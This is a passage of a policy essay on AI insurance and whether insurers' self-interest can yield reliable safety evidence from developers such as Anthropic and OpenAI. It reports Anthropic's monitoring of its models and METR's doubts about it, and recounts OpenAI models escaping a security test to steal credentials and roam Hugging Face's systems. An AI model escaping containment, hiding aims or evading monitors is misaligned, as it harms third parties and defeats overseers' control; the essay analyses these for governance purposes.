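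Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the rating with eight claims. Broadly, it argues that the models probably can't do much serious harm in secret, that they probably don't have dangerous hidden aims, and that if they did, safeguards would probably stop most of the harm. Anthropic thinks its safeguards are "likely" to prevent a catastrophe from flaws it knows about, but only "somewhat likely" to prevent one if a model has pervasive harmful aims that nobody has noticed.

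An appendix describes how Anthropic monitors its own use of the models. Some systems review a model's actions afterwards, while others block actions before they happen. The report also says that models may be better at acting in secret than Anthropic believes, and may recognise more often that they are being tested.

METR reviewed this section in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

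The reason the risk was low matters to an insurer because a policy sold in August 2026 would run until August 2027, and Anthropic would release more capable models in the meantime. Safeguards might continue to keep the risk low if they were the reason. But if the risk was low because the models were limited, each new model would weaken the case that it was still low, and the insurer would be covering a risk that neither Anthropic nor METR had assessed.

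METR worked from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. After reading them, METR thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The examples remain confidential, so outsiders can't judge how serious they were. But examples could change a reviewer's mind because they can show what a monitoring system missed, which a description of what it should catch does not.

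Even a modest difference in monitoring could change the price of insurance. Suppose an insurer expects a developer's agents to attempt 100 harmful actions in a year. If monitoring stops 95 percent of them, five get through. If it stops only 80 percent, 20 get through, and the insurer should expect four times as many claims.

An insurer that read only the public report would have seen the "low" rating and the description of the monitoring, but no sign that an outside expert found the confidential evidence less reassuring. If it had also read METR's review, it would have known that the monitoring was probably worse than it looked, but not by how much. To set a premium, it would have needed to see the examples or pay someone to test the monitoring.

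METR's review had limits. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight, and they based it only on the internal report, before METR staff received their wider access. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions after hearing Anthropic's comments.

Earlier in the year, METR had found a more basic problem with the evidence in Anthropic's February report. Anthropic had concluded there was very little risk that its models could automate research and so contribute to a catastrophe. That conclusion relied partly on a staff survey, and METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the survey was too small and its questions too crude to show much. It still agreed with the conclusion because of its own tests and other evidence that had appeared since, but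 it would probably have rejected it on the report's evidence alone. An insurer that read only METR's verdict might have thought the report was sound.

Wider access let METR see more evidence, but it could not publish most of the important parts. In November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the August report. METR agreed that the risk had been low in July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. On the same day, it published a broader study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR reported there that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

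METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what kind of evidence was missing. Anthropic said it had removed information that could help other AI developers move faster. That is a good reason to withhold the information from the public, but a weaker reason to withhold it from an insurer, which does not build AI models and could sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic might still hesitate to share it if the insurer also covered OpenAI.

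## Whether AI developers need insurance enough to open their files

A company that does not want insurance can ignore an insurer's questions. The hardware chain had reason to answer them because it could otherwise have lost £400,000 of credit from one supplier. An AI developer will share confidential test results or incident logs with an insurer only if the developer, or someone it depends on, needs the cover.

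### AI cover at the end of 2026

Most insurance for AI losses is still silent coverage, which comes from policies that neither mention nor price AI. Suppose a shop's chatbot tells customers that a rival sells stolen goods. If the rival sues, the shop's general liability insurer may have to pay because nothing in the policy excludes the claim. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, cites an estimate that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents is silent. The estimate comes from a group led by AIUC, which sells explicit AI coverage.

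Insurers whose policies cover AI without mentioning it rarely ask policyholders about it. Lockton Re, a reinsurance broker, wrote in February 2026 that general liability insurers "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks". The most common kind of AI cover therefore produces almost no safety evidence.

Many insurers are now preparing to remove the cover instead of asking more questions. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI, described in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026). The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the third removes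 it for injury and damage caused by a company's products or completed work. ISO defines generative AI as a trained model that can create content such as text, images or code, according to *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026). That definition would include nearly any product built on Claude or ChatGPT.

More than 60 insurers applied to use AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators had reportedly approved over 80 percent of such requests by April. Approval doesn't require an insurer to use an exclusion, and AIG has said it has no current plans to use its own. But a lawyer who handles insurance disputes told Jergler that wider use would probably follow the rise in filings. ISO's parent company confirmed in July that it was also drafting exclusions for AI agents.

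Some insurers have written their own, broader exclusions. W.R. Berkley's proposed exclusion applies to any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. If a patient fell in a hospital and her lawyer alleged that AI scheduling software had left the ward short of nurses, the insurer could refuse the claim even if the software had nothing to do with the fall.

CSIS also reproduces a chart, adapted from work by the broker Aon, that compares 14 AI risks with eight kinds of business insurance and marks 90 of the 112 combinations "excluded". This makes the gap in coverage look bigger than it is, because a business needs only one policy to cover a given loss. Bodily injury caused by AI, for instance, is excluded from cyber policies but still insurable under general liability and product liability policies. The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that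 fears about insuring AI were exaggerated, since insurers were already paying some AI claims under ordinary policies and a dedicated market would develop as it had for cyber risk.

That dedicated market exists but is small. Armilla offers up to $25 million of cover per policyholder and AIUC up to $50 million. The insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines in June 2026, and underwriters at Beazley now ask structured questions about how an applicant governs its AI. AI-related claims have ranged from 812 Canadian dollars, in the Air Canada chatbot case, to $1.5 billion, in a copyright settlement by Anthropic. An insurer that cannot predict how large the next claim will be has good reason to set low limits.

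### How much cover OpenAI and Anthropic have

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through Aon. *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* adds that another person familiar with the policy thought the figure was much lower. Both sources agreed that the cover fell far short of what OpenAI might lose in the lawsuits against it. CSIS repeated the $300 million figure in 2026, but it is best read as a disputed upper estimate from 2025.

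Kevin Kalinich of Aon said that insurers in general "don't yet have enough capacity for [model] providers". Capacity is the amount of money insurers are willing to put at risk. A large company can buy several billion dollars of property insurance because its factories are unlikely to burn down all at once. But insurers worry that one faulty model could cause thousands of losses on the same day.

On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned sale of shares to the public. In the filing, Anthropic warned that one insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related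 incident'* (2026) reports that Anthropic also said its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage".

Companies fill prospectuses with warnings partly to protect themselves from shareholders who might later sue, so this one is not a forecast. But its mention of expertise matters because more capital would not help an insurer that cannot judge the risk, and Anthropic holds much of the information needed to judge it.

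The prospectus also disclosed uncapped indemnities, which are promises to pay someone else's losses with no maximum, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). These probably include Anthropic's promise to protect business customers from copyright claims over what its models produce. If 500 customers published text that Claude had copied from the same novel, Anthropic could owe money on all 500 claims.

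Anthropic has already had one loss too large for its insurance, a $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors whose books it had copied. Sellers reports that insurance did not fully cover the settlement, and CSIS describes the money as coming from Anthropic's own balance sheet.

Anthropic could afford to go without insurance. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) calculates from the prospectus that the company had raised about $141 billion and still had $131 billion. The table compares the remaining $131 billion with the insurance available.

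| Amount | What it is |
|---|---|
| $25 million | Armilla's maximum cover for one policyholder |
| $50 million | AIUC's maximum cover for one policyholder |
| Up to $300 million | OpenAI's reported cover in 2025 (disputed) |
| $1.5 billion | Anthropic's copyright settlement |
| $131 billion | Anthropic's funds in October 2026 |

Anthropic has also promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, so these funds protect it less than their size suggests. Still, a $50 million policy would make little difference to a company this large.

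### What a refused policy costs

When a trade credit insurer withdraws its credit limit on a buyer, the buyer may have to start paying suppliers in advance within days. But an AI developer that is refused insurance can keep training and selling its models without interruption, and it saves the premium.

Suppose an insurer offers Anthropic $300 million of liability cover for $25 million a year, and there is a 5 percent chance each year of a claim that uses the whole amount:

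0.05 × $300 million = $15 million

Without the policy, Anthropic would save the $25 million annual premium and pay an average of $15 million a year in losses, leaving it $10 million a year better off. Its worst year would cost about 0.2 percent of its $131 billion. If the insurer also demanded confidential test results, Anthropic would have even less reason to buy the policy.

A $15 million claim, however, could ruin a start-up with $20 million in the bank, so the start-up might willingly answer a long questionnaire and let testers attack its product. Specialist insurers can therefore ask more of small companies that build on other companies' models than of the companies that make those models.

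Instead of buying ordinary insurance, large developers can also insure themselves through a captive, an insurance company that they own. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for some of their cyber and platform risks, and OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered setting them up. A captive has no independent reason to question its owner, but captives often buy reinsurance, and a reinsurer that took on part of the risk could ask its own questions.

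Large developers may still want some insurance. Anthropic advertised for a *Head of Insurance & Business Risk* to build its insurance function "from the ground up" and help shape how insurers understand AI risks. A developer that wants insurers to understand its risks may be willing to share some information with them, but it can choose what to share.

Directors' and officers' insurance may give insurers more leverage. It protects a company's managers when someone sues them personally. Sellers reports that Anthropic's prospectus disclosed rising costs for this insurance. If a serious incident halved Anthropic's share price, shareholders might accuse the directors of hiding the danger. The law limits what a company may pay on its directors' behalf in some shareholder lawsuits, so the company's wealth does not fully protect them. An insurer could reasonably ask what the board knew about safety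 tests and when. But it would mainly care whether the company had misled investors, so a developer that had disclosed an alarming test result might look safer to it than one that had hidden a milder one.

A developer will also disclose a lot when it needs something badly enough, such as buyers for its shares. Anthropic's prospectus ran to roughly 400 pages and discussed its lawsuits, its safety risks and the limits of its insurance. But these disclosures were not verified. The prospectus's cover page states that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document.

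Even Anthropic could not pay for the very largest losses. If one of its models caused $500 billion of damage, the company would go bankrupt and its victims would bear most of the loss. No insurer offers cover on that scale, and the company's owners have limited reason to buy it, because they cannot lose more than the company is worth.

### Asking through customers, lenders and suppliers

An insurer with no leverage over Anthropic might still have some over the businesses that use Claude. Companies often refuse to deal with suppliers that cannot prove they are insured. If the hospital group required proof of insurance before buying an AI system, the developer would need a policy no matter how rich it was.

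This pressure is weaker in AI than in most industries because customers have so few developers to choose from. CSIS reports that even large companies accept contract terms from AI developers that they would refuse from other suppliers. Even a customer that insisted on proof of insurance would probably ask for only a few million dollars of cover, which the developer could buy without showing an insurer anything important.

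The contracts show that developers have more bargaining power. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and other developers offer similar terms. Suppose the hospital group pays a developer £100,000 a year and a fault in the model costs the group £3 million. The group could recover at most £100,000, except on copyright claims, which developers usually cover separately. The same cap would apply to the group's insurer, so the threat of a lawsuit gives the developer little reason to cooperate.

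The insurer does have a strong reason to ask about the model, since it would bear most of the £3 million. But a hospital group that uses Claude cannot let its insurer inspect the model, because the group doesn't control it. So far, some insurers have avoided this problem by not covering such customers. AXA XL's generative AI cover, launched in 2024, is for companies that develop or run their own models, which an insurer can inspect, and not for those that use a service such as ChatGPT.

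Restricted models are even harder to assess. Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model because it was so good at finding security flaws. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in a June 2026 analysis that insurers could not evaluate such models and had to "price uncertainty rather than risk". A cyber insurer might have no right to test Mythos even if the model could be used to attack thousands of its policyholders.

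A company harmed by a model may not be the developer's customer. In July 2026 the AI company Hugging Face disclosed that an intruder had stolen credentials and moved through its systems for about four days. OpenAI later acknowledged that the intruder was one of its own models. During a security test, OpenAI's models had escaped onto the internet and targeted Hugging Face as a likely source of the test's answers. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a full log of what the models had done, along with $100 million of computing for shared defences. OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS wrote about the case. An insurer that paid Hugging Face's losses would also have had difficulty getting the logs, because it would have had no contract with OpenAI either. It could have sued and asked a court to order OpenAI to produce them, but that could have taken years.

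Insurers could exert more pressure if many of them asked the same questions. If insurers covering half of American hospitals charged 20 percent more to cover any agent built on a model whose developer had refused to share incident data, hospitals would have a reason to switch models, and the developer would lose sales. Such a surcharge is the closest AI equivalent to cutting a credit limit. But insurers that agreed on it could break competition law, and an insurer that imposed it alone might lose its customers to a cheaper rival.

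Lenders have more direct leverage, since a developer that wants to borrow money for data centres has to meet their terms. Loan agreements commonly require the borrower to keep certain insurance, so a bank could insist that a developer hold $1 billion of liability cover. However, insurers may not be willing to sell that much, and the bank would then have to drop the condition or lose the loan to a competitor. A lender that financed a data centre for Anthropic would also mostly want to know whether Anthropic could keep paying for it over the next ten years, and would care about a dangerous test result mainly if it threatened those payments.

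Trade credit insurers could assess developers too, as buyers of computing. Suppose that Anthropic's $800 billion of commitments were spread evenly over eight years, or $100 billion a year, and that its suppliers gave it 60 days to pay:

$100 billion ÷ 365 × 60 ≈ $16 billion

Anthropic would owe its suppliers about $16 billion at any one time. Coface sends decisions above €40 million to head office, and Anthropic's debt would be hundreds of times that, so insurers could probably cover only part of it. To set a limit, they would look at Anthropic's cash, its revenue and the lawsuits against it. They would not need to know whether Claude could help someone make a pathogen, unless they expected Anthropic to stop paying its bills within a couple of months as a result. And because Anthropic now has to publish financial information for its shareholders, a credit insurer could learn much of what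 it wanted without asking.

### Making cover compulsory

A law that banned developers from operating without insurance would give insurers the leverage they lack. CSIS describes how powerful such a requirement can be in shipping. Nearly all major oil terminals require tankers to have liability insurance. In 2012 the United States and its European allies cut off that insurance for most tankers carrying Iranian oil. The tankers could no longer unload because ports turned away uninsured ships, and Iran's oil exports fell sharply.

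Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, has called for governments to require AI companies to carry liability insurance, as nuclear plant operators must. If a law required $1 billion of cover before a developer could release a new model, an insurer could delay the release by refusing to sign until it saw the test results. Anthropic could not rely on its $131 billion instead, because the law would require a policy even from companies able to pay claims themselves.

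The requirement would be hard to introduce while so little cover is available. If OpenAI could find at most $300 million of cover in 2025, a law requiring $1 billion might have stopped it from releasing any models, however safe. A lower requirement would be easier to meet but would leave most of the losses from a catastrophe uninsured. The law would also have to stop developers from using their own captive insurers, or they could comply without any outsider seeing their files.

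Compulsory cover would also give private insurers great power over who may develop AI. CSIS acknowledges that insurers are not democratically accountable and need not consider public interests beyond their own losses. An insurer might refuse a safe developer because it had already covered too many others, just as a trade credit insurer can cut a sound buyer's limit to protect its own capital. The developer could then lose its business. The law could let it appeal to a public body, but that body would need enough expertise to judge the developer's safety itself.

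### A backstop that developers have to earn

CSIS recommends a government backstop for catastrophic losses, licensed verifiers, a national incident database and a working group on exclusions, but it does not propose compulsory insurance. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers, sponsored the report, so the report's support for that idea is not entirely independent.

A backstop is a government promise to bear losses above or alongside what private insurers pay. The version that CSIS prefers has three layers. The developer's own insurance would pay first, up to about $500 million. A pool funded by the whole industry would pay next, up to some tens of billions of dollars, and the government would pay after that. Suppose the pool held $20 billion and one model caused $30 billion of losses:

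| Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|
| The developer's own insurance | $0.5 billion |
| The industry pool | $20 billion |
| The government | $9.5 billion |

The pool might do more than the government to open developers' files. If four developers shared its costs equally and paid after a disaster, each would owe $5 billion even though only one of them had caused it. Google would then have a financial reason to care about OpenAI's safeguards, and its engineers would know what to ask. But OpenAI would be least willing to show its secrets to a competitor's engineers, so the pool would probably need independent inspectors.

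The government could also attach a condition to its promise. Britain's 2009 top-up scheme was open only to insurers that had signed a statement of principles, and an AI backstop could be open only to developers that gave insurers their incident logs and access for testers. A developer might then share information to get protection that no private insurer could sell it. But if the government refused to pay when a developer had hidden an incident, the victims would suffer for the developer's dishonesty. It could instead pay the victims and recover the money from the developer.

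Critics of backstops worry about moral hazard. The AIUC-led group, which broadly favours government involvement, warned that the American backstop for terrorism works as a subsidy. CSIS answers that a layered scheme leaves insurers and developers with money at stake, and that it would cost nothing if no catastrophe happened. The claim about cost is too optimistic, because the promise of government support can make developers more reckless long before any payout.

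The government would also have to define an AI catastrophe in advance. After the NotPetya cyberattack in 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion of losses, and they did not settle until January 2024. An AI disaster could be even harder to classify, because thousands of businesses might suffer small losses from the same faulty model without at first realising that the losses had a common cause. Nuclear accidents are much easier to identify, since the United States has only about a hundred commercial reactors, all in known locations. CSIS would therefore delay the backstop until the government had better data on losses, and it points to no bill that would create a backstop.

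Investors could supply some of the money through catastrophe bonds. Suppose an AI insurer issues a three-year, $500 million bond. Investors hand over the money and receive high interest. If a defined catastrophe happens, the insurer keeps the $500 million and uses it to pay claims. Otherwise the investors get it back. These bonds could spread the risk well beyond the insurance industry. But investors would want to know how likely they were to lose their money, and few could inspect a developer themselves, so the insurer would need to give them safety evidence that many people could read. The bond's price could also inform the public, because a sudden jump in the interest investors demanded would show that they had become more worried. But the price could only reflect what investors knew, and without a developer's confidential test results they might be guessing.

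### Licensed verifiers

A law could also require developers to open their files to someone other than an insurer. Under CSIS's proposal, governments would license independent verification organisations, expert bodies that check AI systems against measurable standards. An insurer could then rely on the verifier's findings, much as a trade credit insurer relies on audited accounts.

Connecticut adopted the idea in June 2026. From July 2027, the state may license up to five verifiers in a pilot. Taking part is voluntary, but a company whose system passes can use that as evidence if someone sues it. An Ohio bill would go further by creating a legal presumption that a company with a verified system is not liable for the kinds of harm the verifier checked. It was still in committee in early August. One California bill would create private certifying bodies, and another would establish oversight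 of AI auditors. Illinois and New York already require the largest developers to have outside audits, but neither state licenses the auditors or sets rules for their independence.

The strongest requirements are in the Great American AI Act, a draft that six members of Congress from both parties released in June 2026. Developers that make the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to hire a licensed verifier within a year, and again every six months. They would have to show the verifier unredacted material, subject to protections for trade secrets, or face fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. At the maximum rate, fines for one violation lasting a year would total $365 million, more than OpenAI's reported insurance cover.

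The draft would give the verifier access, but an insurer would still have to persuade the developer to pass on the results. A developer that had already paid for a good report would probably be glad to share it, since doing so might reduce its premium, but one with a bad report could decline to buy insurance.

Liability protection could also weaken insurers' leverage. If Ohio's bill passed, a verified developer would be harder to sue, so it would need less liability cover. Its insurer would also expect fewer claims and have less reason to check the verifier's work. The state might then get a careful inspection from the verifier but no second one from the insurer.

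The legal scholar Gabriel Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers. Before the 2007–2008 financial crisis, companies could shop around for the credit rating agency that gave them the best grade, and Weil expects developers to do the same with verifiers. CSIS replies that verifiers would need a public licence and that the Connecticut and Ohio measures ban verifiers' staff from owning shares in the companies they check. These rules would help, but a verifier that wanted to be hired again in six months would still have a reason to be lenient. A regulator could remove much of that incentive by choosing each developer's verifier.

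At least one leading AI developer accepts that some checks should be compulsory. Anthropic presented a draft safety bill to lawmakers in Congress in October, according to *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (Ghaffary, 2026). In November it delayed training its next model and called for mandatory checks on AI, according to *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* (Sellers, 2026).

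### Better data and clearer policies

The cheapest of the CSIS proposals is a national database of AI incidents, run by the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology. Part of the reporting would be voluntary and modelled on aviation, where pilots report near misses in return for anonymity and some protection from punishment. But companies would have to report severe incidents in health care and critical infrastructure. Illinois already requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and the Great American AI Act includes federal reporting rules.

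Even Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, two academics who doubt that insurers make good regulators, support mandatory collection of incident data. But if the database left out developers' names, insurers could use it only to estimate average risk. An insurer might learn that one in 500 businesses with an AI booking agent has a serious incident each year. Without knowing whether those incidents mostly involved Claude or ChatGPT, it could not charge more for the riskier model. The database would therefore give a careless developer no new reason to open its files.

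CSIS also argues that AI incidents are safer to disclose than cyberattacks, because a report that a chatbot invented a medical code does not help an attacker. That is true of most everyday mistakes, but not of the Hugging Face case, in which OpenAI's models escaped by using a previously unknown security flaw. Reports of the most serious incidents would sometimes need to stay secret until the flaws involved were fixed.

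The remaining proposal, a working group of state and federal officials, would need no new law. The group would recommend how broad AI exclusions should be, map which losses American businesses can no longer insure, and set a deadline for insurers to state whether each kind of policy covers AI. In 2019, Lloyd's similarly began requiring insurers to say clearly whether their policies covered cyber losses.

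A deadline would probably lead some insurers to exclude AI that they now cover silently, as CSIS concedes. Those insurers would then have no reason to ask about it. But a hospital group that learned it had no cover for its AI booking agent might buy a specialist policy, and the specialist insurer would want to test the agent. If enough businesses did this, insurers would start to collect evidence about how AI systems behave in use. Much of it would come from the businesses, which can share their own logs without the developer's permission. Insurers would still have no access to the developer's unreleased models and internal safety tests.

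## Whether an insurer's interest in its own losses produces reliable safety information

If a law made AI developers buy insurance, insurers could refuse coverage until they had seen the developers' test results and incident logs. Each insurer would decide what to check and which answers to doubt with the aim of protecting its own money, so outsiders could rely on its findings only where its losses match the harm they are worried about.

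### An insurer pays when it is wrong

Suppose a verifier charges a developer $500,000 to check its models and misses a flaw that later causes $50 million of harm. The verifier's reputation may suffer, but it keeps the fee. An insurer that missed the same flaw might have to pay the $50 million, so it has a reason to check more carefully, and to keep checking once it has sold the policy.

Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) made this case for insurance in general in *Outsourcing Regulation*. In a shorter version for the Cato Institute, they point out that a government agency does not pay for the harm when its information is wrong, whereas an insurer that sets inaccurate premiums loses profit and may eventually go out of business.

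Gabriel Weil objects to letting AI developers choose their own verifiers and thinks AI policy should instead use insurers' interest in their own losses. Supporters of verifiers reply that the government could revoke a lenient verifier's licence. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, answers that the government would need experts who could second-guess the verifier's technical judgements. If it had them, it would have much less reason to use private verifiers.

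Weil would instead require developers to carry liability insurance. The government would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers could pay, neither of which involves judging an AI model. The insurer could hire the same testing firm a developer would have hired, but the firm would then answer to a client that loses money if the tests are wrong. Weil thinks an amendment could add this requirement to the FRONTIER Act, which members of the House of Representatives introduced in July 2026 as the successor to the Great American AI Act draft.

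He also expects insurers to charge more when they can't tell how risky a system is. For example, an insurer might put a developer's yearly chance of causing $50 million of harm anywhere between 2 and 10 percent. It would then assume 10 percent and charge a premium of at least $5 million. If the developer gives testers access and they narrow the range to between 2 and 4 percent, the premium could fall to $2 million, saving the developer $3 million a year.

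Paid testing works well in some industries. Manufacturers pay Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical goods, and its mark is widely trusted. Weil argues that this works because the people who buy a heater are usually the ones it might burn, so they want a strict tester. AI accidents can harm people other than the customers, as in the Hugging Face case, so customers alone would put too little pressure on developers to find a strict verifier.

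But insurers also need to keep their customers. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) expect brokers and clients to press AI insurers for light, unobtrusive assessments, and to switch insurers if they don't get them. Weil counters that a lenient insurer will charge too little and lose money on claims. However, those losses may take years to appear. With a 5 percent chance of a claim each year, an insurer covering one developer has about a 60 percent chance of going ten years without one. An insurer covering 1,000 businesses that use AI would learn of its mistakes much sooner, but there are only a few leading developers to insure.

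Even an insurer that fears claims will not check everything. Ben-Shahar and Logue defend insurers' practice of investigating applications only after a claim, because it costs less than checking them all. But this practice leaves many of the statements in an insurer's files unverified, and after a catastrophe the check would come too late to help the victims.

### What the insurer does not pay for

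In trade credit insurance, the insurer pays for the event it is trying to predict. If it expects the hardware chain to pay and the chain defaults, it bears £270,000 of a £300,000 insured debt. It does not bear the other losses if the chain's employees lose their jobs or other companies fail too. But the insurer and a supplier deciding whether to sell on credit both want to know whether the chain will pay.

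An AI insurer bears only the harm that its policy covers, and only up to a limit. If the covered harm is X, the deductible is d and the limit is L, the insurer pays:

min(max(X − d, 0), L)

An insurer pays for harm above the deductible, up to the policy's limit. With a $10 million deductible and a $300 million limit, it pays $300 million whether the harm is $310 million or $100 billion.

Suppose each year a developer has a 5 percent chance of causing $50 million of harm and a 0.1 percent chance of causing $100 billion. Its policy covers both harms, with a $300 million limit and no deductible.

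| Risk | Average yearly cost to the insurer | Average yearly cost to society |
|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of $50 million | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| 0.1% chance of $100 billion | $0.3 million | $100 million |
| Total | $2.8 million | $102.5 million |

If a test finds a flaw and fixing it halves the more common risk, the insurer and society each save $1.25 million a year. If a second test finds a flaw and fixing it halves the rarer risk, the insurer saves $150,000 and society saves $50 million. The second test is worth 40 times as much to society as the first, but on these figures the insurer would pay only about an eighth as much for it.

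The insurer also has little reason to find out how bad a catastrophe could become. If the developer could limit the $100 billion harm to $1 billion, society would save an average of $99 million a year, but the insurer would save nothing because either harm would use up the whole policy.

A higher limit would bring the insurer's interest closer to society's. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, estimates that any one company could buy at most about $20 billion of commercial cover.

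| Policy limit | Insurer's yearly saving if the rarer risk halves | Share of society's saving |
|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $150,000 | 0.3% |
| $2 billion | $1 million | 2% |
| $20 billion | $10 million | 20% |

Even at $20 billion, people other than the insurer would get most of the benefit. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) suggests covering extreme risks with catastrophe bonds because traditional insurance can't handle them.

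Weil accepts that premiums will reveal little about the most extreme risks. If the harm is far more than the insurer could pay for, the insurer has no more at stake than a verifier hired by the developer. He would therefore make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep some public oversight. These additions are sensible, but they rely on the law to make the information reliable because the insurer's own losses no longer do.

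He also argues that insurers would reduce catastrophic risk without meaning to, because many precautions prevent both small and large accidents. Better containment during security tests could have stopped OpenAI's models from reaching Hugging Face, and might one day stop a much worse escape. The argument is convincing for containment, protection against theft, and monitoring of AI agents. It is less convincing for testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, because an insurer worried about chatbots that invent refund policies has no reason to run that test.

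### Harms that never become claims

A liability insurer pays only when someone can hold its policyholder responsible. Weil and Arnold (2025) told a Californian policy group that insurance was unlikely to work without liability. *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (Geistfeld, 2026) reports that many legal scholars think AI's opacity will usually make it infeasible to prove that a developer was negligent or its product defective. Suppose a bank's AI system wrongly rejects 2,000 loan applications. The applicants may never learn why, and if they don't sue, the insurer has no financial reason to look for the error. Trout also points to harms that spread thinly across society, such as the decline of local newsrooms, where nobody can say which company harmed whom.

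Near misses produce no claims either, but an insurer may still want to know about them because they can predict claims, as the early fires at Cometsambre did. Weil would also let courts award punitive damages for near misses, in proportion to the catastrophe the developer nearly caused. This would give developers a new reason to be careful, but insurers would share that reason only if their policies covered the awards.

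The information an insurer wants also depends on which losses the policy covers. Ben-Shahar and Logue note that an insurer covering a driver's own injuries has no reason to count the harm the driver does to others. Similarly, an insurer covering only the hospital group's lost income would want to know how often the group's booking agent breaks down, but not how often the agent's mistakes injure patients. A liability insurer would want to know about those injuries.

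A liability insurer can also cut its costs without making anyone safer. Suppose it faces a 5 percent chance each year of a $50 million claim and has $1 million to spend on reducing its expected losses. Safety work would lower the chance of an accident to 4 percent and save the insurer an average of $500,000 a year. Spending the money on lawyers instead could lower the chance of having to pay for an accident to 2 percent and save an average of $1.5 million a year, so the insurer would choose the lawyers even though the chance of an accident would still be 5 percent.

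Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) warn in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* that insurers may avoid collecting detailed incident data if they fear that people suing their policyholders could obtain it. Trout is far more hopeful about insurance but shares this concern, writing in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) that sometimes "lawyers are a safer investment than investments in safety". He would require companies to disclose incidents and make developers liable for certain catastrophes even if nobody can prove negligence. Lawyers would then have less to argue about, so preventing accidents would be a better use of the insurer's money.

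A different problem is that once damage exceeds a developer's assets and insurance, more damage costs it nothing, as an essay in Noema points out. Compulsory insurance helps with a small developer because the insurer, unlike the developer, has money to lose. It helps much less with Anthropic, whose $131 billion is several times what Trout thinks any company could insure.

### Shared faults, yearly policies and reinsurance

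Suppose an insurer sells $1 million policies to 1,000 hospitals, each with a 1 percent chance of a full claim in any year. It will pay an average of $10 million a year. If the hospitals use unrelated systems, it will usually have around ten claims a year. If they all use one model and a fault would affect them all at once, it will usually have no claims, but about once a century it will owe $1 billion.

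A shared fault gives the insurer a strong reason to examine the model. One good test could protect all 1,000 policies, so the insurer can justify spending far more on it than any hospital could. Ben-Shahar and Logue describe a similar effect with hidden tracking devices in cars. Drivers buy too few of these devices because they also deter thieves from stealing other people's cars. Insurers often give drivers a 20 percent discount for installing one.

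However, the insurer could also limit its loss from one fault to $50 million by covering no more than 50 hospitals that use the same model. It would need to know which model each hospital uses, but not whether the model is safe.

Yearly policies limit how far ahead an insurer needs to look. Weil thinks they suit AI because insurers can reassess a developer whenever it starts a major training run, releases a model's weights, or finds capabilities beyond those already tested. This would keep their information up to date. But an insurer whose policy ends in December 2027 has little reason to ask whether the developer's training methods will produce an uncontrollable model in 2029.

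A new insurer can also end up paying for an earlier insurer's mistakes. If a policy covers only claims made during the year, an insurer that overlooks a flaw in 2027 may pay nothing for a lawsuit in 2031. If the policy covers any harm that began in 2027, the insurer remains responsible, but the underwriters who sold the policy may have left by 2031. Trout notes that this can tempt underwriters to price policies too low and leave the losses to their successors.

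Reinsurance divides the incentive between the insurer and the reinsurer. In the example with the $300 million limit, suppose the insurer keeps the first $50 million of any loss and a reinsurer takes the remaining $250 million. Halving the chance of the $100 billion disaster now saves the insurer $25,000 a year and the reinsurer $125,000. The reinsurer has more reason to investigate, but the developer is not its customer, so the reinsurer may have to rely on information collected by an insurer that cares mostly about smaller accidents.

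### Competition and exclusions

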